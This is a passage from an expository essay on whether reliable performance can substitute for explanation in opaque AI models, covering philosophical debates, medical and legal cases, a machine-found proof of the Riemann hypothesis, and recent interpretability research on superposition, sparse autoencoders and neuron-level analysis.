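That person could delete a frequency and see what happens, but would learn the effect of only that change. An explanation lets people predict the effects of changes that nobody has tried, and can suggest which are worth trying. For example, *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the circular method to predict that a network built to keep its numbers on a circle would skip the long period of memorization.

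People can answer the questions on the right of the table in advance only if they have an explanation. They can answer some of these questions by trial and error instead, but a trial may be expensive or, as with the pneumonia patients, dangerous.

| System | Operational knowledge answers | Only explanatory knowledge answers in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding network | Does it get every pair right? | Which parts could we remove without harm, and why? |
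| Pneumonia model | How well does it predict deaths under the hospital's usual care? | Would its low-risk patients be safe with less care? |
| Language model with a helpful prompt | How much does the prompt raise accuracy on problems like these? | What makes the prompt work, and which untried prompts would work as well? |
| Scaling law | What loss will a somewhat larger model reach? | Why does the loss fall, and what would stop it from falling? |
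| AlphaZero | Which move does it choose in this position? | What makes the move good, and where else would the same plan work? |

Knowing why a system behaves as it does doesn't include knowing how to operate it, either. Someone who understands the circular method perfectly may not know what settings to use when training a network that relies on it, or how often a particular copy makes mistakes. Nanda and colleagues' simple formulas fitted 433 of the 512 hidden units well, but you have to run the network to find out whether the other 79 cause errors.

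## Whether reliable operation is enough without an explanation

People can safely use the adding network as a calculator without knowing anything about circles, because they can check every answer in advance. With most systems, people can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs and have to rely on the system for the rest. Hospitals, courts and laboratories already rely on opaque models in this way, and philosophers disagree about whether good test results are enough to justify that reliance.

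### Justified because it is usually right

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Most people can recognize a friend's voice on the phone without being able to say how. They are still justified in believing that it's the friend, because they are nearly always right. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result *computational reliabilism*. Their argument is roughly this:

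1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right.
2. People can find out whether a computation is usually right without following its steps.
3. So people can be justified in believing the results of a computation that is opaque to them.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for the second premise. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements. The second is agreement between models built in different ways. For example, researchers compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed populations linked by travel. The third is the past successes and failures of similar methods. The fourth is expert judgment, which they consider weak on its own. Engineers rely on scaling laws in much the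 same way, since the formulas have a better record than any theory of why they hold.

Unlike Goldman, who didn't require people to know that a process is reliable, Durán and Formanek expect researchers to have reasons for trusting their methods of checking. Those reasons rest on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and warns that a high score isn't the same as reliability. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from non-criminals. Given one photo of each kind, it identified the criminal about 95% of the time. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, it did no better than chance, so it had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán argues that nobody should believe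 its classifications even so, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no established science connects it to the shape of a face. Critics later suggested that the network might have been detecting smiles.

Durán therefore wants evidence from links to accepted scientific knowledge and scrutiny by scientific communities, as well as from technical performance. This makes the theory more plausible, but it requires part of what an explanation would supply. People have to know which features the network responds to, as with the mole network.

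### Reliable under which conditions?

Even a true claim about reliability covers only a certain range of conditions. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) discusses a neural network that replaced a slow part of a climate model. The network was accurate on its test data but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees Celsius warmer than in its training data. This is a serious fault in a climate model because people use such models largely to study conditions that have not occurred yet.

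AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has done much better than the network in the climate model. One reason is that scientists already had an almost complete library of the basic shapes, so a new protein seldom differs much from everything in the training data. The climate network had no such advantage. Buijsman and Durán note that computational reliabilism provides no way to work out the range of cases for which a model is reliable. Durán accepts that a model may be reliable only locally, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology. It was successful in the United States, but only a fraction of its results in South Korea and Denmark matched the local doctors' best diagnosis.

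Ruling out rare errors also takes many tests. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake to show that a system fails less than once in a thousand cases, and about three million to show that it fails less than once in a million. These limits apply only to cases like those tested.

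*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers what a doctor should do when a system disagrees with them. Reliabilists might advise following whichever is right more often. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time about whether a patient has a certain disease, the doctor is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 22% of cases, and the system will be right in 61% of those. Following the system is better than ignoring it, but would still be wrong in 39% of disagreements. The paper concludes that computational reliabilism does not yet solve the problem.

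*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) restates the theory more cautiously. In this version, a system's reliability gives people a *defeasible* reason to act on its output, meaning one that further information can override. An explanation could supply that information, for instance by showing that the system had not used a symptom the doctor could see.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

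In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models by comparing them with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks these practices were reasonable because there was good evidence that the drugs worked.

London also argues that medical explanations are often less trustworthy than test results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people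 taking the supplements were developing more cancer and dying at a higher rate than the others.

London concludes that if doctors can accept an unexplained drug because it has passed careful tests, they can accept an unexplained model for the same reason. Rejecting the more accurate system would harm patients for the sake of an explanation that doctors don't normally require.

But researchers test a drug on the kind of people who will take it and compare them with others who don't, so the trial shows what the drug causes. Developers usually test a model on stored records. A good score shows that the model's outputs match what happened to past patients, but not what will happen once doctors act on those outputs. A drug also stays the same after its trial, whereas developers update models, and hospitals replace their scanners and change how they keep records.

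London points out that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in drug trials, so doctors have to use their judgment in applying trial results. But all patients share a biology that changes very slowly, which gives doctors some reason to expect a drug to work in similar people even if they don't know how it works. They have no comparable reason to expect a network to handle images from a new scanner as it handled images from the old one.

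London's own recommendations largely answer this objection. They include limiting each system to tasks it has been tested on, comparing it with standard care in trials, and continuing to check it afterwards. The comparison with drugs therefore supports using a model that has passed such a trial, but it gives much less support for using a chatbot that will answer any medical question, because nobody could run a trial for every use.

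### Good scores for the wrong reasons

The pneumonia model from the previous section shows how much can depend on whether a system is tested on old records or in a trial. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case in 2015. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, the neural network assigned the higher risk to the one who had died about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for an older statistical method.

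The test could not reveal the problem with asthma, because the test patients had received the same care as those in the training data. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them would be correct on the test set. But if a hospital sent them home because of that prediction, four times as many would die as the model predicted.

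London replies that the network correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, which was how likely patients were to die under the usual care. All patients' records reflect the care they received, so the same problem affects other patients. Caruana and colleagues found a similar pattern in people with a history of chest pain. London adds that being able to read a model's rules doesn't show that its correlations are causal.

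That is correct, but without a rule they could read, the researchers might have learned of the danger only from a trial in which some asthma patients were sent home and died.

In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported another hidden failure, in an image classifier that recognized horses in a standard collection of photographs about as well as a deep neural network did. Using a method that marks which parts of an image contributed to the output, they found that the classifier often relied on a line of text in the corner that named the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. The classifier no longer recognized the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a sports car a horse after they pasted the tag onto the car's picture.

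The test photographs came from the same collection, so relying on the tag improved the score. A test on photographs without tags would have revealed the problem, but someone would first have had to suspect the tags. Even a partial explanation can help people decide what to test.

### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term *intellectual debt* for what people build up when they use answers without knowing why they are right. Zittrain's main example is aspirin, which chemists first made in a pure form in 1897. Scientists explained how the drug works in stages, though Zittrain dates the explanation to 1995. John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation, and the work of 1995 showed how it blocks the enzyme that makes them.

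Zittrain doesn't think people should avoid all intellectual debt, and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it. The debts become a problem when they accumulate. Drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of drugs. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Unexplained models raise the same problem when the output of one becomes an input to another.

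Zittrain illustrates this with two booksellers on Amazon. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest new copy of a book about flies cost over $1.7 million. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $1.7 million after 41 rounds.

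Neither rule was opaque, so explaining every system separately would not prevent such loops. But because both rules were simple, Eisen could work out what was happening by watching the prices for a few days. This would have been much harder if both sellers had used neural networks that took hundreds of factors into account. Each seller could also have tested its own system thoroughly without finding anything wrong. Zittrain therefore suggests keeping a shared record of where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which answers most need explaining.

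### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Human judgment is opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that no person could meet. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
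2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about this.

To support the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues point out that people often don't know their own motives and make up reasons after they have decided. A loan officer may sincerely cite an applicant's income when the real reason was a neat haircut. When we ask someone to justify a decision, we expect a few sentences about what they wanted and believed, not an account of their brain activity. People may be content with so little partly because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions, as Young (2022) reports.

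Zerilli and colleagues contrast this with a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which considered it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think a machine should give the kind of explanation we accept from people.

Hill disputes the second premise, arguing that one of two equally opaque decision-makers may have a much more dangerous hidden part. People's hidden mental processes are fairly similar and long familiar to us, while those of AI systems vary with their data, design and goals, and change quickly. Hill's most dramatic example, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, is speculative, but the point also applies to discrimination. Officials know many of the ways loan officers can be prejudiced and can look for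 them, but a model might disadvantage people through a combination of factors that no one has thought to check.

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) describes a case in which the kind of explanation we accept from people is not enough. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and the flight-control software repeatedly pushed it down. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would not tell engineers how to prevent another crash. They needed to know that the system depended on a single sensor.

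Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people design algorithms and can change them, so they are more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than for another person's. The argument is strong for the 737 Max, because engineers could read its software. For a trained network, the argument gives people a good reason to want an explanation of the design, but they may not be able to get one.

We can also question people and hold them to their answers. Even if a judge's stated reasons didn't cause the ruling, a higher court can examine whether they justify it, and giving those reasons puts the judge under pressure to treat similar cases the same way. A model's developers could generate equally fluent reasons for every output, but these would provide this kind of accountability only if the developers promised that the model would act on them and checked that it did.

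Models are easier to test than people in one respect. An examiner who suspects age discrimination can submit the same loan application repeatedly, changing only the age, whereas a loan officer would remember the first application. But this only finds problems that the examiner thinks to look for. A model's mistakes can also spread further than a loan officer's. An applicant whom one officer turns down unfairly can try another bank, but that may not help if both banks use the same model.

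Zerilli and colleagues are right that most people affected by a decision don't need an account of every weight in the model, but that doesn't mean they should be satisfied with a score alone.

### Using models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop trying to explain black boxes and use interpretable models instead. One of Rudin's examples is an alternative to COMPAS, the commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin and colleagues used data from Florida to produce a model with three rules. It predicts a new arrest within two years for:

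- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else and is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant's lawyer can see at a glance that youth counts against the client and argue that it shouldn't.

Rudin denies that people generally have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and number of offences. The Rashomon effect, described earlier, supports this, because if a great many models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple. The pneumonia data support it too. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a model to them that adds up a separate curve for each risk factor, plus terms for some pairs of factors. Its score was about 0.86, as good as the old neural network's, and doctors could correct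 the curve for asthma by hand.

Readable models can't replace opaque ones everywhere. Nobody has found a readable model that matches deep networks at recognizing objects in photographs or translating text. Choosing a less accurate model because it is readable can harm people, and London has called a general preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If an opaque system finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 87, choosing the readable one means missing three more cancers in every hundred.

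*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that accuracy matters little if doctors don't use the system. Suppose doctors would find 80 of the 100 cancers on their own. If they followed the opaque system only half the time and otherwise trusted their own judgment, they would find about 85. They would do better with the readable system if they always followed it. This is a good reason to test doctors and systems together. Without such tests, nobody can tell whether doctors would follow the readable system more often, or whether they would follow it when it was wrong.

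### Who controls the science?

For scientists, the question is partly who remains in charge of their research. Paul Humphreys worried that opaque methods would push people out of the centre of science. Ratti tests this worry with two conditions for what he calls epistemic control, both of which can be met to varying degrees. *Tracking* requires that a method's results respond to the standards of the field. *Tracing* requires that scientists can follow how the method arrived at those results.

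Ratti argues that whether opacity matters depends on the goal. The models that predict best in cancer genomics use so many features that biologists can't turn them into an account of which molecules do what. These models therefore can't explain how a cancer develops. But when biologists only want to sort tumours into types, Ratti thinks they keep control, because they can compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements.

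People also make many choices that shape a model, such as deciding that missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm, or that a dataset should represent poorer districts even if their records have gaps. These choices give scientists less control than Ratti suggests. People chose the photographs and the scoring method for the horse classifier, too, and it still learned to rely on the source tag. The laboratory measurements are the better safeguard because they come from outside the dataset.

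Ratti also argues that biologists who adopt opaque models tend to take up questions about prediction and classification, which the models handle well, and to put less effort into finding mechanisms. If that happens, reliable operation may come to seem sufficient partly because scientists have stopped asking about mechanisms.

### A proof that needs no trust in its author

A mathematical proof is an unusually clean test for both sides, because a computer can check it completely. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step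 against fixed rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Nobody needs to know how Claude works to accept the result. Similarly, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check 83 and 97 with one multiplication, whether they came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess. People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, since the computer would also certify a proof of something else. But the statement takes only a few lines, so mathematicians can check it themselves.

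A checked proof goes beyond what reliabilists require. They would accept Claude's answer if Claude were usually right about mathematics, but once the proof has been checked, it doesn't matter how often Claude is wrong.

Mathematicians can also use the result before they understand the proof. According to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the proof establishes a more general hypothesis as well. The correctness of Gary Miller's fast 1976 test for prime numbers depended on that hypothesis, so the test now has a complete justification.

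Yet mathematicians want understanding from a proof as well as certainty. In September 2026, before this proof appeared, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI had solved important open problems, but said that solving problems is only a means to understanding and a rough measure of it. According to a summary by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026), they reason that a famous problem is valuable largely because solving it has usually required new ideas, which mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn them. If companies try to maximize the number of problems solved, they may get the solutions without the ideas.

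The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers gives an example of learning from a problem without solving it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 each time. Fourth powers lead to a constant 24 after one more round of differences. He would not have learned any of this from a certificate that the theorem was true.

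Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied to the declaration in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians may have to interpret AI proofs collectively, as they do this one.

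The comparison is fair about length, but mathematicians wrote the classification, and whoever wrote each part presumably understood it. People trying to understand a proof found largely by a machine may have to start from nothing, but they can start, because every step is available and has a definite meaning, unlike the weights of a network. A shorter version of the Riemann proof, with 76,000 lines, appeared on November 25, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it as well. At ten seconds a line, reading the original full-time would take more than 20 years. Reading the shorter version would take about five weeks, and understanding it will take longer.

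### When an outside check can replace an explanation

An outside check can completely replace an explanation when people only need to know whether a particular result is right and the check settles that. Examples include the Lean proof, the two factors of 8,051, and the security operator in an earlier section who looks at the video and sees no weapon. The check has to be independent of the system's mistakes. The test photographs with source tags did not meet this requirement. People also have to understand what the check establishes.

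Often nobody can check each result before using it, so people have to rely on the system's success rate. This can be enough if the tests resemble the conditions of use, if people repeat them when the system or the conditions change, and if mistakes are either rare enough to accept or are noticed in time to correct. A spam filter easily meets these requirements, because a user can look in the spam folder. In medicine, people should test what happens when doctors act on a prediction, as well as whether the prediction matches old records. If such a trial would be too dangerous, an explanation may be the only acceptable way to find a fault beforehand.

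A system's success rate doesn't show what would happen under conditions that nobody has tested. It also doesn't give a reason to a person who is entitled to one. Knowing that a bank's model is right 95% of the time doesn't help a loan applicant work out what to change before applying again.

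## How much of a current model can be explained

To explain a language model, people need parts they can identify, such as its neurons. Researchers tried neurons first because they were the obvious candidates, then largely gave up on them because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, whose own findings had helped establish that view, argued that researchers had misread the evidence.

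### Why networks looked tangled

The simplest way to find out what a neuron does is to run many inputs through the network and collect the ones that activate it most. If they are all pictures of cars, "car" is a reasonable label. This worked for some neurons in image networks, but others, which researchers call polysemantic, responded to unrelated things. One in a classifier called InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models had polysemantic neurons too. Anthropic (2023) described one that responded to academic citations, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website.

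A polysemantic neuron is hard to use in an explanation. If a neuron responds to both citations and Korean text, we can't tell from its activation alone which one is present, and switching it off may disturb how the model handles both.

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic developed the *superposition hypothesis*, which became the leading account of why such neurons exist. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that if each of a network's 1,000 neurons stood for one concept, the network could represent at most 1,000 concepts. A useful model needs far more. A later post, *The Story So Far*, gives a simple way around the limit, which is to use pairs of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so the network could represent many more concepts, but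 it would confuse some combinations. A cat on a chair activates all three neurons, and so does a cat with some bread, so the code works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues used directions instead of pairs. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations may be positive or negative, and must represent three concepts. Each concept gets an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

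A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect A, a later unit multiplies the two activations by A's coordinates, adds the products, and applies ReLU. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and ReLU turns the negative totals into zero, so all three detectors are correct. When A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the detectors for A and B both output 0.5 instead of 1. If each concept independently occurs in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 0.03%, so the layer can represent a third concept with only rare errors. Larger layers do much better because they have room for many arrows that are almost at right angles. Two random arrows in a layer of 1,000 units typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 here.

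The first unit in this example responds to all three concepts, so it is polysemantic. But a neuron can be polysemantic even when the layer has enough units for every concept, which is why the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition. If a layer with two units represents only two concepts, but their arrows point halfway between the units' axes, each unit responds to both concepts. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't prove that a network has too few units for its concepts.

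### Sparse autoencoders as the remedy

If concepts are directions, researchers can look for the directions and ignore the neurons. Their main tool has been the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes a layer's activations, x, and computes:

f = ReLU(W·x + b)

x′ = V·f + c

The list f is much longer than x, and researchers call its entries features. Training lowers the squared difference between x and x′ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries in f. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the penalty keeps most features at zero for any given input.

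Three features are enough to separate the concepts mixed together in the two units above. The activations (1, 0) equal 1 times A. They also equal 2A + B + C, but those coefficients add up to 4 instead of 1, so the penalty favours the first description. Each feature then stands for one concept, although neither unit does.

In 2023 Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. A year later the company found millions of features in Claude Sonnet, a model then in use. *i am the golden gate bridge* recounts that these features responded to the same concept across languages and in both text and images. When researchers amplified one of them, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This was good evidence that the feature affected the model's behavior as well as matching a topic.

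A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the explanation omits whatever it misses. Researchers choose how many features it has, so the list of concepts depends partly on that choice. It can also find plausible features in a network with random weights, a problem discussed in the next section. For practical tasks such as detecting a topic, methods that learn from labelled examples often do better. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems on which it could measure progress.

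### Tracing circuits in a production model

Features are a list of parts. To explain an output, researchers also have to find out how the parts produce it. In March 2025 Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its interpretability research, carried a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model already in commercial use. Jack Lindsey and colleagues proceeded roughly as follows:

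1. They trained features to reproduce what the neurons in each layer compute, and added back the remaining error so that the output for a given prompt matched the original's.
2. For that prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to every later feature and to the output.
3. They deleted the weak contributions and grouped similar features, which left a diagram that a person could read.
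4. They changed some of the features inside the real model to check whether its output changed as the diagram implied.

In one case, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model output "Sacramento". For this one output, the account meets Woodward's standard because it correctly predicts the effect of a change.

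Lindsey and colleagues reported that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples came from that quarter. Most of the prompts were short. Even a successful diagram leaves out part of the computation, including why the model's *attention* (the mechanism that carries information between token positions) went where it did. The figure is the share of prompts for which the researchers themselves judged the insight satisfying. It does not mean that they understand a quarter of the model, as is sometimes assumed.

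Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, later reduced the computation needed to trace circuits by using the model's own neurons instead of a second network. They found that accounting for a behaviour takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features. A circuit of around 100 neurons was enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. On questions like the one about Dallas, small groups of neurons carried out steps such as getting from a city to its state. If neurons work as well as features, the main practical reason for training autoencoders no longer holds.

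Another method describes a model's activations in ordinary English. Anthropic (2026) trained one language model to turn a set of activations into text and a second to turn the text back into activations, and rewarded the pair when the result matched the original. The company used these descriptions while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They can help an auditor decide where to look, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, which doesn't guarantee that a reader will draw true conclusions from the text.

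### "Already clean"

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October, presents its thesis as a working hypothesis. Its author, Cammarata, worked at OpenAI before joining the interpretability company Goodfire. He begins by re-examining the classic examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found another example, in which a network seemed to be storing "car" in a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata now says the network wasn't storing anything there, because no later neuron takes that combination as input. He also knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

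He also retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. With the same training data and network size, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then varied the network's size 300-fold. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. They did not mix more unrelated things together, which they should have done if a shortage of neurons caused the mixing. This is direct evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, but classifying photographs is a much simpler task than modeling language.

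Cammarata proposes that most seemingly polysemantic neurons in language models have spread from one meaning to related ones, which he calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its uses were unrelated.

Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. In most recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that it computes from its inputs, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs may have different uses. Cammarata therefore counts each neuron as two *poles*, one for each sign. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, that another 7% have two related functions, and that 2–4% are not yet understood.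 Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so 2–4% of its poles is roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

He contrasts this with a project he started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two percentages aren't directly comparable. In the earlier project, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, and the researchers tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. The descriptions captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons. A neuron could easily have one main function and still fail that test, for example because its weak activations are erratic. Tools and models have improved since 2023, but some of the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes from using an easier test.

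Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate is rough. It depends on how weak an activation the auditor is willing to examine and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He says he gave a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

### What Goodfire's tests measure

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with experiments on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent check on his essay, but its tests are much more precise.

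Like Kimi K3, the model has blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that the model's predictions depend little on weak activations. This helps anyone who wants to label neurons, because labels tend to fit strong activations best. The experiment didn't test whether anyone can understand the 320 remaining neurons.

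Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on the purpose. For a model with a loss of 2, the rise is about 0.06, which typically lowers the probability of the right token by about 6%. The 2022 scaling formula predicted a difference in loss of roughly that size between Gopher and Chinchilla. An average can also hide the complete loss of a rare ability, as with the model that learns to add.

In the next test, AI agents investigated neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A language model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This measures whether a description picks out the right general topic. Random passages seldom mention ships, so "ships" would score well as a description of the *Titanic* neuron. A harder test would require the model to distinguish passages about the *Titanic*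 from passages about the *Lusitania*.

The figure is less useful than it sounds because most concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of passage. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires strongly, along with 4,995 in which it doesn't, so only about 2% of the passages it picked out would be correct.

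Tigges and colleagues also tested how much of what a neuron does is captured by its description. They removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then put back activations that a judge had estimated for each token from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such method could repair. This test is more demanding than the one with random text because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires and whether those differences matter to the model. The agents also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is difficult to do with a description that only fits old examples.

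Tigges and colleagues conclude that most neurons have either a single role or one main role that matters far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What the critics dispute

Nanda thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). He told MIT Technology Review that the work was interesting but didn't much change the overall picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

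Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main function somebody can name. Hilton's figure is about how the model works, which includes what all those neurons do together. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

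Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, which is a reason to look for replications. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

The first large test covers only the claim about weak activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. Larger models in the same family need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls, so larger models still need more neurons per token.

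| Family | Smallest and largest model tested (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

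The largest Gemma model uses 286,000 neurons for a single token. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two working years to go through them, so the number of neurons matters more to that person than their share of the total. Explaining one behaviour is a far smaller job than keeping all of a model's predictions intact. Arora and colleagues, for example, needed about 100 neurons to control verb agreement.

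inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out an expert that the model uses for every token, which Tigges and colleagues hadn't touched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%, so the disagreement is about the size of the effect. A more serious problem is that in two other models, neurons in experts looked selective largely because the model sends each expert similar tokens. A neuron that only ever receives computer code will seem to specialize in code. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this happens in the model Goodfire used, and thinks it may not.

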